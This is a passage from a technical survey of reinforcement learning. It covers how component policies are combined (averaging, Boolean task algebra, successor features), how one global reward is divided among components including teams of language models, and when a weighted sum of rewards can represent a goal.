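In a simulated test of averaging, a robot arm pushed a cylinder across a table. Some policies learned to push it to a given horizontal position and others to a given vertical position, with the other coordinate left free. Averaging the values from one policy of each kind gave a policy for reaching a particular point. For three such points, the averaged policies left the cylinder 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 from the target, compared with 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 for policies trained directly on those points. The spread between runs was about as large as these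 errors, so the two approaches performed about equally well. The component policies conflict very little in this task, because each was trained to control a coordinate that the other leaves free.

Haarnoja and colleagues also averaged the values of DDPG, an algorithm with deterministic policies, for which the bound is infinite. The errors were 0.19, 0.12 and 0.09, so averaging can work even when the bound gives no assurance. With NAF, another deterministic method, the error was 0.02 at one point but 0.43 at another, against 0.15 for direct training.

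The researchers then trained a real Sawyer robot arm to stack Lego blocks, which it did in all 20 trials. With an obstacle in the way, the stacking policy hit it every time and still stacked the blocks in 3 of 10 trials. A separately trained avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all 10 trials.

This is good evidence that averaging can work on a physical robot, but the two tasks were not independent. The same team wrote both rewards and built some agreement into them by also rewarding the avoidance policy for moving towards the target block.

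Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, replace the bound with an exact correction. For a combined reward $b\,r_1 + (1-b)\,r_2$, with $b$ between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$Q_b^*(s,a) = b\,Q_1^*(s,a) + (1-b)\,Q_2^*(s,a) - C_b(s,a)$$

The correction $C_b$ measures the future disagreement between the two policies, and the agent has to learn it as a function of $b$. It can do so without experience of the combined task and, in principle, without information beyond what was needed to learn the two component policies. The method therefore recovers the best policy for every weighting of two tasks, but requires more training before combining them. The correction is much harder to estimate with more than two tasks.

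### One goal or another

Averaging suits an agent that should serve two goals at once. If reaching either goal is enough, there is an exact rule for a restricted class of tasks. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, consider tasks that end when the agent reaches one of a set of final states. If each task has its own best values $Q_i^*$, then the best values for the "or" task are

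$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_i Q_i^*(s,a)$$

In the corridor, suppose that each step costs 0.1, that the wanted end gives 1 and the other end 0, and that there is no discounting. An agent three steps from the left end and five from the right has these values:

| Step | Left-end task | Right-end task | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The maximum sends the agent to the nearer end and gives the correct values, while the sum gives no reason to choose either direction.

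The entropy-regularised version uses a soft maximum, with non-negative weights that add up to 1:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \tau \log \sum_i w_i \exp\big(Q_i^*(s,a)/\tau\big)$$

With equal weights and values of 0.7 and 0.3, this formula gives 0.52 at a temperature of 1 and 0.63 at a temperature of 0.1. As the temperature falls towards zero, the result approaches the larger value, 0.7, and the weights stop affecting it. A designer can therefore use weights to favour one goal over another only if the policy stays somewhat random.

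The proof explains why the conditions are so strict. Van Niekerk and colleagues work with $Z = \exp(Q/\tau)$ in place of $Q$. In a non-final state,

$$Z(s,a) = e^{r(s,a)/\tau} \times \big(\text{average of } Z(s',a') \text{ over a reference policy}\big)$$

where the reference policy is a fixed policy, such as random choice, from which the agent pays a penalty for departing. This equation is linear in $Z$, so a weighted sum of solutions is another solution, but only if the factor $e^{r(s,a)/\tau}$ is the same in every task. The rewards may therefore differ only in the final states. Random transitions or a discount factor below 1 would break the linearity, because an average or a power would then come between the value and its exponential. The tasks must share deterministic transitions and the same final states, and use undiscounted rewards.

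The shared penalty per step also puts the goals on a common scale, since a terminal reward that is higher by 1 offsets the penalty for ten extra steps at 0.1 each. The rabbit's modules don't meet these conditions, because neither of their tasks ends and their rewards differ at almost every step.

### "And" and "not"

The maximum has no equally simple counterpart for "and". In a building with four rooms, one task might accept either top room and another either left room, so the combined task accepts only the top-left room. When the agent is near the top-right room, its values for the "top" task describe how to reach that room, not the top-left one. Averaging doesn't solve this either, because a room that satisfies only one of the tasks still earns half the reward.

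Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, store more information in each solution. Their extended value $\bar Q(s,g,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when finishing anywhere other than goal $g$ carries a very large penalty. For each goal separately, "or" takes the higher of the two tasks' values and "and" takes the lower. "Not" adds the values from a task that accepts every goal and a task that accepts none, then subtracts the value from the task being negated. The agent then picks the goal and action with the highest resulting value.

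Suppose that the agent is 5 steps from the top-right room and 15 from the top-left. Each step costs 0.1, a wanted room gives 2 and an unwanted room gives −0.1. The best values are then:

| Goal | "Top" task | "Left" task | "And" (lower value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Top left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent passes up the nearer room and goes to the one that satisfies both tasks.

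Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that these operations give the optimal values under the same conditions as the maximum. For the operations to follow a full set of logical rules, every final state must also have one of only two rewards, one for wanted goals and one for unwanted goals. With two base tasks, the agent can solve 16 combinations without further learning. In a version with 40 goals, it needed seven base tasks, while a method limited to "or" needed 40.

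Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that even seven base tasks are more than necessary. With two possible terminal rewards, an extended value is the reward along the best route to a goal plus the reward at that goal, and the route doesn't depend on the task. The agent can therefore learn just two value functions, one for when every goal is wanted and one for when none is. For any new task, it works out which goals are wanted, then takes their values from the first function and the other goals' values from the second. Logic can combine the component tasks exactly in this setting because they differ only in which goals are wanted.

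### When moves can go wrong

The exact rules depend on deterministic transitions. Suppose one action reaches goal A with probability 0.9, a second reaches goal B with probability 0.9, and each otherwise reaches neither goal. A third action always reaches A or B, with equal probability. The third action is best when reaching either goal counts as success, because it never fails. But its value is only 0.5 in each separate task, so the maximum rule gives it a lower value than the other two actions, which each get 0.9.

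Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that this problem can grow exponentially. When transitions are random, some worlds have a different best action for every non-empty set of wanted goals, which means 65,535 different best actions for 16 goals. They conclude that no rule that takes a maximum or a weighted average over a small number of stored value functions can always find the best action.

In practice, the damage depends on the amount of randomness. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their four-room agent with moves that sometimes went in the wrong direction and with other conditions broken, such as shared final states. The combined policies were still the best possible or very close to it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof used grids with up to 16 rooms and raised the probability of a wrong move from 0 to 0.5. The combined policies stayed close to the best return at low probabilities and fell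 further below it as the probability rose. The original Boolean method declined faster than the one with two value functions, perhaps because its repeated operations pass on errors in the learned values. This difference disappeared in a video game that the agents played with neural networks.

### Successor features

Tasks that share features can have rewards that differ in every state. A feature is a number that describes what happened in a step, such as whether the rabbit ate or whether the wolf caught it. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward of every task as a weighted sum of the same features $\phi_i$:

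$$r(s,a,s') = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a,s')$$

Each new task has its own feature weights $w_i$. For each policy $\pi$ it has learned, the agent stores the successor features $\psi_i^\pi(s,a)$, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature $i$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The value of $\pi$ on the new task is $\sum_i w_i\,\psi_i^\pi(s,a)$. This value is exact because the sum is the earlier identity for a fixed policy, with features in place of component rewards.

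The agent then has the values of all its old policies on the new task. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_j Q^{\pi_j}(s,a)$$

This rule is called generalised policy improvement. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. It can be strictly better, because different stored policies may be best in different states. All tasks must share the same states, actions, transitions, discount factor and features, but the transitions may be random and the weights may be negative.

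In the first corridor, the stored policies are "go left" and "go right". Each has a value of 0.73 on the combined task when the agent starts in the middle. When the agent is next to the left end, stepping into it has a value of 1 and turning back has a value of at most 0.81, so the agent finishes.

The method can still miss a compromise. Suppose a side room two steps from the middle gives 0.6 for each task, or 1.2 in total, and entering it also ends the episode. Neither stored policy enters the room, because even from the cell in front of it, the policy's own end is worth 0.66, more than the 0.6 the room gives for that task. The agent therefore walks to one end for a discounted return of 0.73, when the room would give 1.08. Hunt and colleagues call generalised policy improvement pessimistic because it acts on values that are never too high, and averaging optimistic because it acts on values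 that are never too low.

A second theorem by Barreto and colleagues limits the loss compared with the best policy for the new task. If $w$ is the new task's set of weights and $w_j$ are those of the tasks already solved, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \varepsilon\Big)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest length of the feature vector and $\varepsilon$ the largest error in the stored values. The agent should do well if it has solved a similar task before. But with a discount factor of 0.95, the fraction in front is 40, so the guarantee is weak unless the tasks are very close.

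Barreto and colleagues tested the method in four rooms with three classes of objects. Every 20,000 steps, a new task began and each object class received a new random reward between −1 and 1. Over 250 tasks, the agent's average return was more than twice that of an agent that reused old policies by another method, and that second agent's return was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning. The first agent also did well when it learned the features from its experience in the first 20 tasks. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to rewards that the features cannot represent exactly.

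The need for shared features is a serious obstacle to combining independently designed components. To reuse a FindFood policy in a world with a wolf, the agent needs to know how often that policy leads the rabbit to the wolf. FindFood's designer would have had to record wolf encounters during training, even though FindFood's reward ignores them. Averaging soft values doesn't require this record, but it also doesn't give an exact value for the combined task.

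### What the tasks must share

All of these methods assume that the component tasks take place in the same world, with the same states, actions and transition probabilities. A FindFood module trained on a grid without a wolf doesn't meet this condition, because the wolf can interrupt the rabbit's route to the food. The other requirements differ:

| Method | Transitions | Rewards | Discount factor | Guarantee |
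|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of best values (Adamczyk and colleagues) | May be random | Any bounded rewards | Same | Never below the correct value |
| Average of soft values (Haarnoja and colleagues) | May be random | Any bounded rewards, with the same temperature | Same | Loss limited by the policies' disagreement |
| "Or" by maximum (van Niekerk and colleagues) | Deterministic, with the same final states | Identical except in final states | None (undiscounted) | Exact |
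| "And", "or" and "not" (Nangue Tasse and colleagues) | Deterministic, with the same final states | Identical except in final states | None (undiscounted) | Exact |
| Successor features (Barreto and colleagues) | May be random | Weighted sums of the same features | Same | At least as good as every stored policy |

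## Dividing one global reward among the components

The methods for combining solutions assume that the designer already knows each component's reward. In many systems, only the total reward is observable. For example, a team wins a game or a chain of programs gives a correct answer, but nobody records how much each part contributed. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing this total among the components. The shares are all on the same scale because they are amounts of the same reward. But each component needs a signal that reflects its own behaviour, and the total also depends on what the other components do.

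### Estimating shares from changing combinations

Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, study a single agent whose modules share one body, like the rabbit's. Only some of the modules are active at a time. At each step the agent receives one number, the sum of the active modules' rewards:

$$G = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} r_i$$

No module observes its own $r_i$. Instead, each keeps an estimate $\hat r_i$ for every combination of its own state and the action taken. After each step it compares the total with the sum of all active modules' estimates and corrects its own estimate by a fraction $\beta$ of the error:

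$$\hat r_i \leftarrow \hat r_i + \beta\Big(G - \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \hat r_j\Big)$$

Suppose FindFood's estimate is 0.4, AvoidWolf's is 0.5 and the total is actually 1.5. The error is 0.6, so with $\beta = 0.1$ both estimates rise by 0.06. Each module then uses Sarsa to learn action values from its estimated rewards.

In this example both modules receive the same correction, even if the whole error came from FindFood. The agent can still learn each module's own reward because it keeps changing which modules are active. Suppose three modules each earn a fixed reward per step, and the agent always runs two at a time. If the totals are 5 for A and B, 7 for B and C, and 6 for A and C, then the rewards must be 2 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. Rothkopf and Ballard therefore think varied task combinations help learning, whereas other researchers usually treat them as a complication.

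If the same modules are always active, the total reward cannot determine the constant part of each module's reward. For example, raising FindFood's reward by 0.1 in every state and lowering AvoidWolf's by 0.1 leaves the total unchanged. A constant error of $c$ per step adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to a module's values, which is 10 for $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The two errors cancel while both modules are active, but in a new combination the estimates no longer add up to the total, and the modules must relearn them.

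The fraction $\beta$ must be smaller when more modules are active. With four active modules and $\beta = 0.5$, the four corrections add up to twice the error, so the sum of the estimates becomes equally wrong in the other direction. A fixed $\beta$ can also make a module lose good estimates when it runs alongside modules that have barely started learning. Rothkopf and Ballard instead set each module's $\beta$ to its share of the total uncertainty, so the modules with the most uncertain estimates change the most.

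The method was tested on a five-by-five grid with three food items and a predator. Eating earned a reward of 1, and each step without a collision earned 0.5. Every 50 steps, the program drew a new set of modules from 15 food modules and five predator modules. The estimates approached the true rewards with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.2 but didn't converge with $\beta = 0.5$, probably because of the overshoot just described. Learning was fastest with weighting by uncertainty.

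In a second simulation, a humanoid walked along a path with obstacles and litter, pursuing two or three tasks at a time in episodes of 325 steps. After 1,000 episodes, its modules had recovered rewards of 1 for avoiding an obstacle, 4 for picking up litter and 0.8 for staying on the path. An earlier version of this simulation had given each module its own reward directly.

In both simulations, the researchers computed the total reward by adding component rewards, so the experiments show that modules can recover the component rewards when the total is their sum. If two modules earn a reward only by working together, the total isn't a sum of separate rewards, and no set of estimates fits it exactly.

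### The total without a component

A difference reward doesn't require the total to be a sum. For component $i$ it is

$$D_i = G - G_{-i}$$

where $G_{-i}$ is the global reward the system would have received without component $i$, or with some default action in its place. If the total is a plain sum of independent contributions, $D_i$ is simply component $i$'s contribution. In other cases the differences can add up to more or less than the total. Suppose two components, A and B, both do their work and the total is 1:

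| | Total without A | Total without B | Difference for A | Difference for B | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These figures don't sum to 1, but they work well as learning signals. Because $G_{-i}$ doesn't depend on what component $i$ does, a change in component $i$'s behaviour changes $D_i$ and $G$ by the same amount when the other components' behaviour is fixed. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) follows Wolpert and Tumer in calling a signal "factored" if it ranks a component's actions in the same order as the global reward does.

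The global reward is also factored, but it is much noisier. If 100 components each add an independent random amount with variance 1, the signal each component learns from includes a variance of 99 from the others. Its difference reward contains none of that noise. Wolpert and Tumer's preferred version, the aristocrat utility, replaces $G_{-i}$ with the average total that would result if component $i$ chose its action again from its current policy, so the reward measures how much better or worse the action was than the component's usual behaviour.

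Another option is to require that the shares add up to the total reward. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by adding the components one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each one raises the total. In both rows of the table, A and B get one half each. These shares add up to 1, but they no longer show that the system could do without A in one case and not in the other.

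Difference rewards are reliable only while the other components don't change. If two components are both needed and neither is working yet, starting alone changes nothing, so neither is rewarded for starting. If either one suffices and working carries a small penalty, both may stop at the same moment, and the total reward drops to 0.

Another difficulty is finding $G_{-i}$. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) gives two options, rerunning the environment without the component's action or approximating the result with a model. The first isn't available to a rabbit that has just escaped a wolf, because it can't go back ten steps and try again without AvoidWolf.

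### Several agents and one team reward

Value-decomposition networks avoid these reruns by learning a division of the team's value. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, consider several agents that each observe part of the world and choose their own action, while the whole team receives a single reward. They assume that the value of a joint action is approximately a sum:

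$$Q\big((h_1,\dots,h_d),(a_1,\dots,a_d)\big) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tilde Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed so far, $a_i$ is its action, and each $\tilde Q_i$ is a neural network. During training, the program adds the networks' outputs, compares the sum with the Q-learning target for the team reward, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes this as crediting each agent according to how well its own state and action predict the team's return.

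Unlike the modules in Q-decomposition, these agents have no rewards of their own, and $\tilde Q_i$ need not be the value of any particular reward. The agents also choose separate actions, which removes the trouble with the maximum:

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_d} \sum_i \tilde Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \sum_i \max_{a_i} \tilde Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

When each agent picks its highest-valued action, the resulting joint action has the highest total value. The agents therefore need central coordination only during training and can act independently afterwards.

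Sunehag and colleagues wanted to avoid two known failures. If every agent learns separately from the team reward, it receives rewards that its teammates caused and can't explain them. If one learner controls the whole team, it may learn a policy in which one agent does everything. Their example is two footballers who learn from the number of goals. When the weaker player shoots, the result is usually worse, so that player learns not to shoot and never improves.

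In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward* (2018), Sunehag, Lever and colleagues compared nine designs on seven maze tasks, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes. Every design with value decomposition did better than the separate learners and the ordinary central learner. This is good evidence for the method on small teams, though the researchers built the tasks themselves and every task had only two players.

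A sum cannot represent a case in which the right action for one agent depends on what another agent does at the same moment. Suppose two agents can lift a heavy box together but drop it if only one of them lifts:

| | B lifts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A lifts | 1 | −1 |
| A waits | −1 | 0 |

Suppose agents A and B share a reward of 1 if both lift, −1 if only one lifts, and 0 if both wait. No separate values for A and B add up to the right reward in all four cases. The best-fitting sum depends on how the agents behaved while collecting data. If each lifted half the time, A's average reward was 0 for lifting and −0.5 for waiting, so the fitted values are higher for lifting, which is the correct choice. If each lifted only 10% of the time, the averages were −0.8 and −0.1, so both agents learn to wait and the team gets 0 instead of 1.

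Sunehag and colleagues point to a generalisation by Rashid and colleagues, called monotonic factorisation or QMIX. It lets the team value be any function of the agents' values that never falls when one of them rises. Each agent can still choose its own best action without consulting the others. The function can take the lower of two values when both components are needed, or the higher when either suffices. It still can't represent the box, because lifting is better than waiting if the partner lifts and worse if the partner waits.

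### An auction paid in reward

Credit can also pass from one component to another as payment. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, build an agent from components that each carry out one action, such as a step to the left. In every state the components bid for the right to act, and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays the second-highest bid, carries out its action and collects whatever reward the environment gives. It then sells the resulting state to the next winner. Its profit is

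$$U_t = r_t + \gamma\, b^{\text{highest}}_{t+1} - b^{\text{second}}_t$$

where $r_t$ is the environment's reward and $b$ stands for the bids. Modules that bid from fixed budgets spend points that a designer hands out. Here the currency is the global reward, and a bid is worth making only if reward comes in later.

Suppose the last step into a goal earns 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.9. The component that takes this step can bid up to 0.8 without a loss. The component that acts just before it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from the sale, so it can bid up to 0.72, and the one before that can bid up to 0.648. These maximum bids equal the optimal action values. Each component can set its bid using only its profit from one transaction, and the payments carry the final reward back to the earlier steps.

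In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, the winner's bid doesn't affect the price it pays. A component that bids above its true valuation risks buying at a loss, and one that bids below it risks missing a profit. If valuations are fixed in advance, truthful bidding is therefore best whatever the others do. In the agent, though, valuations depend on later bids, so truthful bidding is only a Nash equilibrium, meaning no component gains by changing its bids if the others bid truthfully.

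Bad equilibria also exist. Chang and colleagues describe two components with valuations of 1 and 2 that bid 100 and 0. The worse component wins and pays nothing, and the better one would have to pay 100 to displace it. The winner's inflated bid also raises the income of the component before it, because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest. Chang and colleagues call this distortion a market bubble. They address it by including every component twice. In the truthful equilibrium, a component and its copy bid the same, so the two highest bids are equal and each buyer pays what the seller receives.

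In simulations of a chain of six states with a reward of 0.8 at the far end, agents without copies failed to find the best policy. Adding copies wasn't enough on its own, because learned bids are partly random and the two highest can still differ. A version that paid sellers the highest bid and charged buyers the second-highest still developed a bubble. The most efficient learner used the second-highest bid for both.

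In another task, an agent chose among trained subroutines for opening a door and reaching one of two goals. When the researchers moved the reward from one goal to the other, the auction adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same subroutines. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that local payments let different parts of the agent learn in parallel. They prove that a good equilibrium exists, but how learning components reach one remains an open problem.

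A programmer couldn't use the auction to combine FindFood with a downloaded AvoidWolf module, because the auction's components are actions with no goals of their own. To use it for the rabbit, the designer would first have to put meals and wolf encounters into one environment reward.

### Rerunning a team of language models

The difference reward is easier to measure when the components communicate in text. Researchers now build systems in which several large language models each do part of a job and only the final result receives a score. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, observe that if everything a model reads is in a written record, a program can return to any point in it, replace one message and run the rest again. Their method, C3, samples several alternative messages, runs the system to the end from each one and compares each message's average score with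 the average of the others. The estimate is unbiased, but only if nothing outside the record affects what follows.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes an agent's contribution instead of replacing it, which changes the baseline for the agent's credit. Suppose a planner's plans lead to a correct answer 60% of the time on average, and the team succeeds 20% of the time without a plan. A poor plan with a 50% success rate gets a credit of 0.3 when compared with no plan, but −0.1 when compared with the planner's usual plans. Both comparisons rank the plans the same way, but Chen and colleagues show that removal shifts all of an agent's credits by an amount that further runs cannot reduce. This shift matters when comparing credits between agents.

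Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a team of two models, one that writes a plan for a mathematics problem and one that solves it. With four continuations per message, C3's ranking of alternative plans correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations. Two such references correlated at 0.73 with each other. A neural network trained to predict the scores from the same runs reached only 0.29.

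With answers limited to 512 tokens (pieces of words), the team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the problems in MATH500, a standard set of competition problems. Training with a method that gave every message in a run the same score brought the team to 74.5%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a partly different set of tests, C3 gained 2.3 points over the untrained team, and a method with a learned predictor gained 1.2.

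Dividing the reward is harder in longer chains. When Chen and colleagues split the runs for a chain's opening message into two halves, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 with two agents and 0.01 with ten. The correlation fell mostly because the first message in the long chain made little difference to the result, which left almost nothing to rank, and not because of measurement noise. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes a further obstacle, which is that the computation required grows with the length of the record and the number of messages.

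COSAC, the method of Deshmukh and colleagues, avoids the extra scoring by returning to the additive assumption. It uses completed runs to fit the team reward as a sum of one term per agent. It then samples how later agents would respond if an agent acted differently, and uses the fitted sum to value those responses. Each agent thus gets credit for its own term and for its influence on later agents. During training on Python programming tasks, the shortfall from the best possible reward was 61% smaller with COSAC than with a shared score. On science questions, it was 17% smaller than with the best competing method of the same type.

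Like a value-decomposition network, the fitted sum with one term per agent can't express the reward in a game that rewards two agents only for choosing different actions. Deshmukh and colleagues had to add terms for pairs of actions before COSAC could assign credit correctly.

### Local rewards that agree with the global one

*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi et al., 2025) uses reruns to train a separate reward function for each component of a system. The components can be language models, search tools or other programs, and their adjustable parts range from model weights to written instructions. Component $k$'s local reward $r_k(x_k,y_k)$ scores its output $y_k$ for the input $x_k$. Wu and colleagues call this reward aligned if an output with a higher local reward than another always leads to at least as high an expected global reward after the later components run.

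To train a local reward, Optimas runs the system up to component $k$ and samples two outputs, $y^+$ and $y^-$. It continues the system from each several times and labels the output with the better average result $y^+$. It then adjusts the local reward to lower the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_k(x_k,y^+) - r_k(x_k,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better output's score rises above the other's. A component can then try many changes against its local reward without a run of the whole system for each. After a change, the other local rewards may be out of date, so Optimas retrains them on a small new sample. It keeps a change only if the global reward improves on a validation set.

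In Optimas, each local reward only has to rank one component's outputs in the order that the global reward would give them. The local rewards don't need a common unit because Optimas never adds them together. This requirement is much weaker than that of additive composition, but it again depends on a global reward that somebody has already defined.

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems, including product recommendation, medical questions and programming. It had the highest score on all five, and they report an average improvement of 11.92% over the best alternative. For two systems, however, they calculated the improvement over a weaker alternative than the best one in their results. Against the best alternative for each system, the average improvement is about 10.6%, and the gains range from 1.8% on medical questions to 22.1% on biomedical search.

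The learned local rewards picked the better of two outputs 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% for medical questions to 91% for programming. GPT-4o, a general language model given the same task and 20 examples, was right about half the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers deliberately varied the quality of the local rewards, closer agreement with the global reward usually led to a better system.

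A local reward also reproduces the peculiarities of the global one. In a question-answering system, the global score measured word overlap with a reference answer, which penalises extra words. The answer generator's local reward also favoured short answers, and Optimas rewrote the instructions to limit answer length.

Wu and colleagues prove only that, even with perfect local rewards, the system reaches a point where no change to a single component would improve it. The system can remain stuck there if improving it requires changing two components together, as with the agents and the heavy box.

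## What must be true of the goals for a sum to represent them

A designer who has component rewards but no global reward first has to decide whether any weighted sum of the components describes what the whole agent should do. Economists and decision theorists have studied the same problem for groups of people and for choices with several attributes. If the designer's preferences don't meet the conditions they found, even an agent that learns perfectly will pursue the wrong goal.

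### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a weighted sum in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His argument is about how a society's preferences relate to those of its members, but it also works for the parts of an agent.

The theorem compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Its first premise is that every part, and also the whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of some number assigned to each outcome. The other premise is Pareto indifference: if every part is indifferent between two lotteries, the whole is indifferent too. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to agents with several objectives. If $V_i(p)$ is the expected utility of lottery $p$ for part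 $i$, then the expected utility for the whole is

$$V(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p)$$

for some constant $c$ and some weights $w_i$, which are the same for every lottery.

With finitely many outcomes, the proof uses linear algebra. Each utility function is a list of numbers, one per outcome, and the difference between two lotteries is a list of the same length. A part is indifferent between the lotteries if its list is perpendicular to the difference, meaning that the products of matching entries add up to zero. By Pareto indifference, any difference perpendicular to all the parts' lists is also perpendicular to the whole's list. This can only be true if the whole's list is a weighted sum of the parts' lists plus a constant.

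A module that maximises its expected return ranks lotteries by expected utility, so ordinary reinforcement learning meets the first premise for the modules. The modules and the combined agent must also use the same probabilities, which separately trained modules may not do.

Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that weights exist, but it doesn't determine them. Every premise still holds if the designer weights FindFood and AvoidWolf equally, gives AvoidWolf a hundred times the weight of FindFood, or gives AvoidWolf a weight of −1, which sends the rabbit towards the wolf. Pitis allows negative weights on purpose, because a group may want to oppose the wishes of a sociopath. To exclude negative weights, the designer also has to require that the whole ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every part does. The weights also depend on the scale of each component reward.

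### A key and a map

Pareto indifference looks harmless, but it fails when the value of one component depends on another. Suppose that a robot needs both a key and a map to reach a treasure. The designer gives one module a reward for having the key and another a reward for having the map. Now compare two lotteries:

| | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Key and map | 1/2 | 0 |
| Key only | 0 | 1/2 |
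| Map only | 0 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total chance of having the key | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total chance of having the map | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The key module's expected reward is the same in both lotteries, because the robot has the key half the time in each. The same is true of the map module. Any weighted sum of their rewards therefore has the same expected value in both. But the designer prefers the first lottery, because the robot reaches the treasure half the time in the first and never in the second. If the items were two copies of the same key, the designer would prefer the second lottery, in which the robot always has one copy.

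Preferences for which a sum is right have a property called additive independence. Fishburn stated it in terms of indifference between special pairs of gambles in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), and Keeney and Raiffa's textbook on decisions with several objectives made such conditions widely known. In the form used by Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, attributes are additively independent if the designer is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute the same odds taken alone. How the attributes occur together must make no difference. The designer's utility is a sum of one function per attribute exactly when this condition holds. For the robot, it comes down to

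$$u(\text{both}) + u(\text{neither}) = u(\text{key only}) + u(\text{map only})$$

If only the treasure matters and is worth 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

A sum can fail even when each attribute is valuable on its own. Bacchus and Grove give the example of a person for whom being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1, and neither 0. This person wants to be healthy whether rich or poor, and rich whether healthy or ill. A gamble with equal chances of both and neither is worth 2.5, while one with equal chances of all four combinations is worth 2. A sum would value the two gambles equally, because each gives a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth.

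These preferences have a weaker property called utility independence, which means that the person's ranking of gambles on health doesn't depend on wealth, and vice versa. Utility independence allows a product as well as a sum. Adding 1 to each of the four values gives 6, 3, 2 and 1, so health triples the value and wealth doubles it. A designer who checks only that more of each component is always better could therefore be wrong to add them.

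One repair is to add a term for the combination. The person's utility is 2 for health, 1 for wealth and another 2 for having both. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) describes the general form, in which each term may depend on a group of attributes and the groups may overlap:

$$U(x) = \sum_{S} u_S(x_S)$$

Here $x_S$ contains the attributes in group $S$. This form is right if the designer is indifferent between any two lotteries that assign the same probabilities to the values of $x_S$ for every group $S$. The plain sum is the special case in which every group has one member. Groups can represent preferences such as a choice of wine that depends on the main course. But whoever writes a group's term has to know about all the attributes in it. If one programmer writes the key module and another writes the map module, neither has any reason to include a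 reward for having both the key and the map.

If additive independence does hold, each module's author can specify most of that module's term separately. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012), each attribute's term is a local value function multiplied by a scaling constant. The food module's author could set the worst food outcome to 0 and the best to 1, then ask what probability of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, is as good as a given outcome in between. That probability is the outcome's local value, and finding it requires no questions about wolves. The scaling constant can't be set from food outcomes alone, because it measures how much going from the worst food outcome to the best adds to total utility.

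### When a goal can be one reward

An agent receives its reward step by step, so a goal has to meet further conditions before a reward function can express it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out these conditions for the reward hypothesis, the claim that a single reward can capture any goal. They treat a goal as a preference relation between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. A suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

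- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- Independence: the preference between $A$ and $B$ stays the same if the designer mixes each with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
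- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step $t$ before both $A$ and $B$ multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1.

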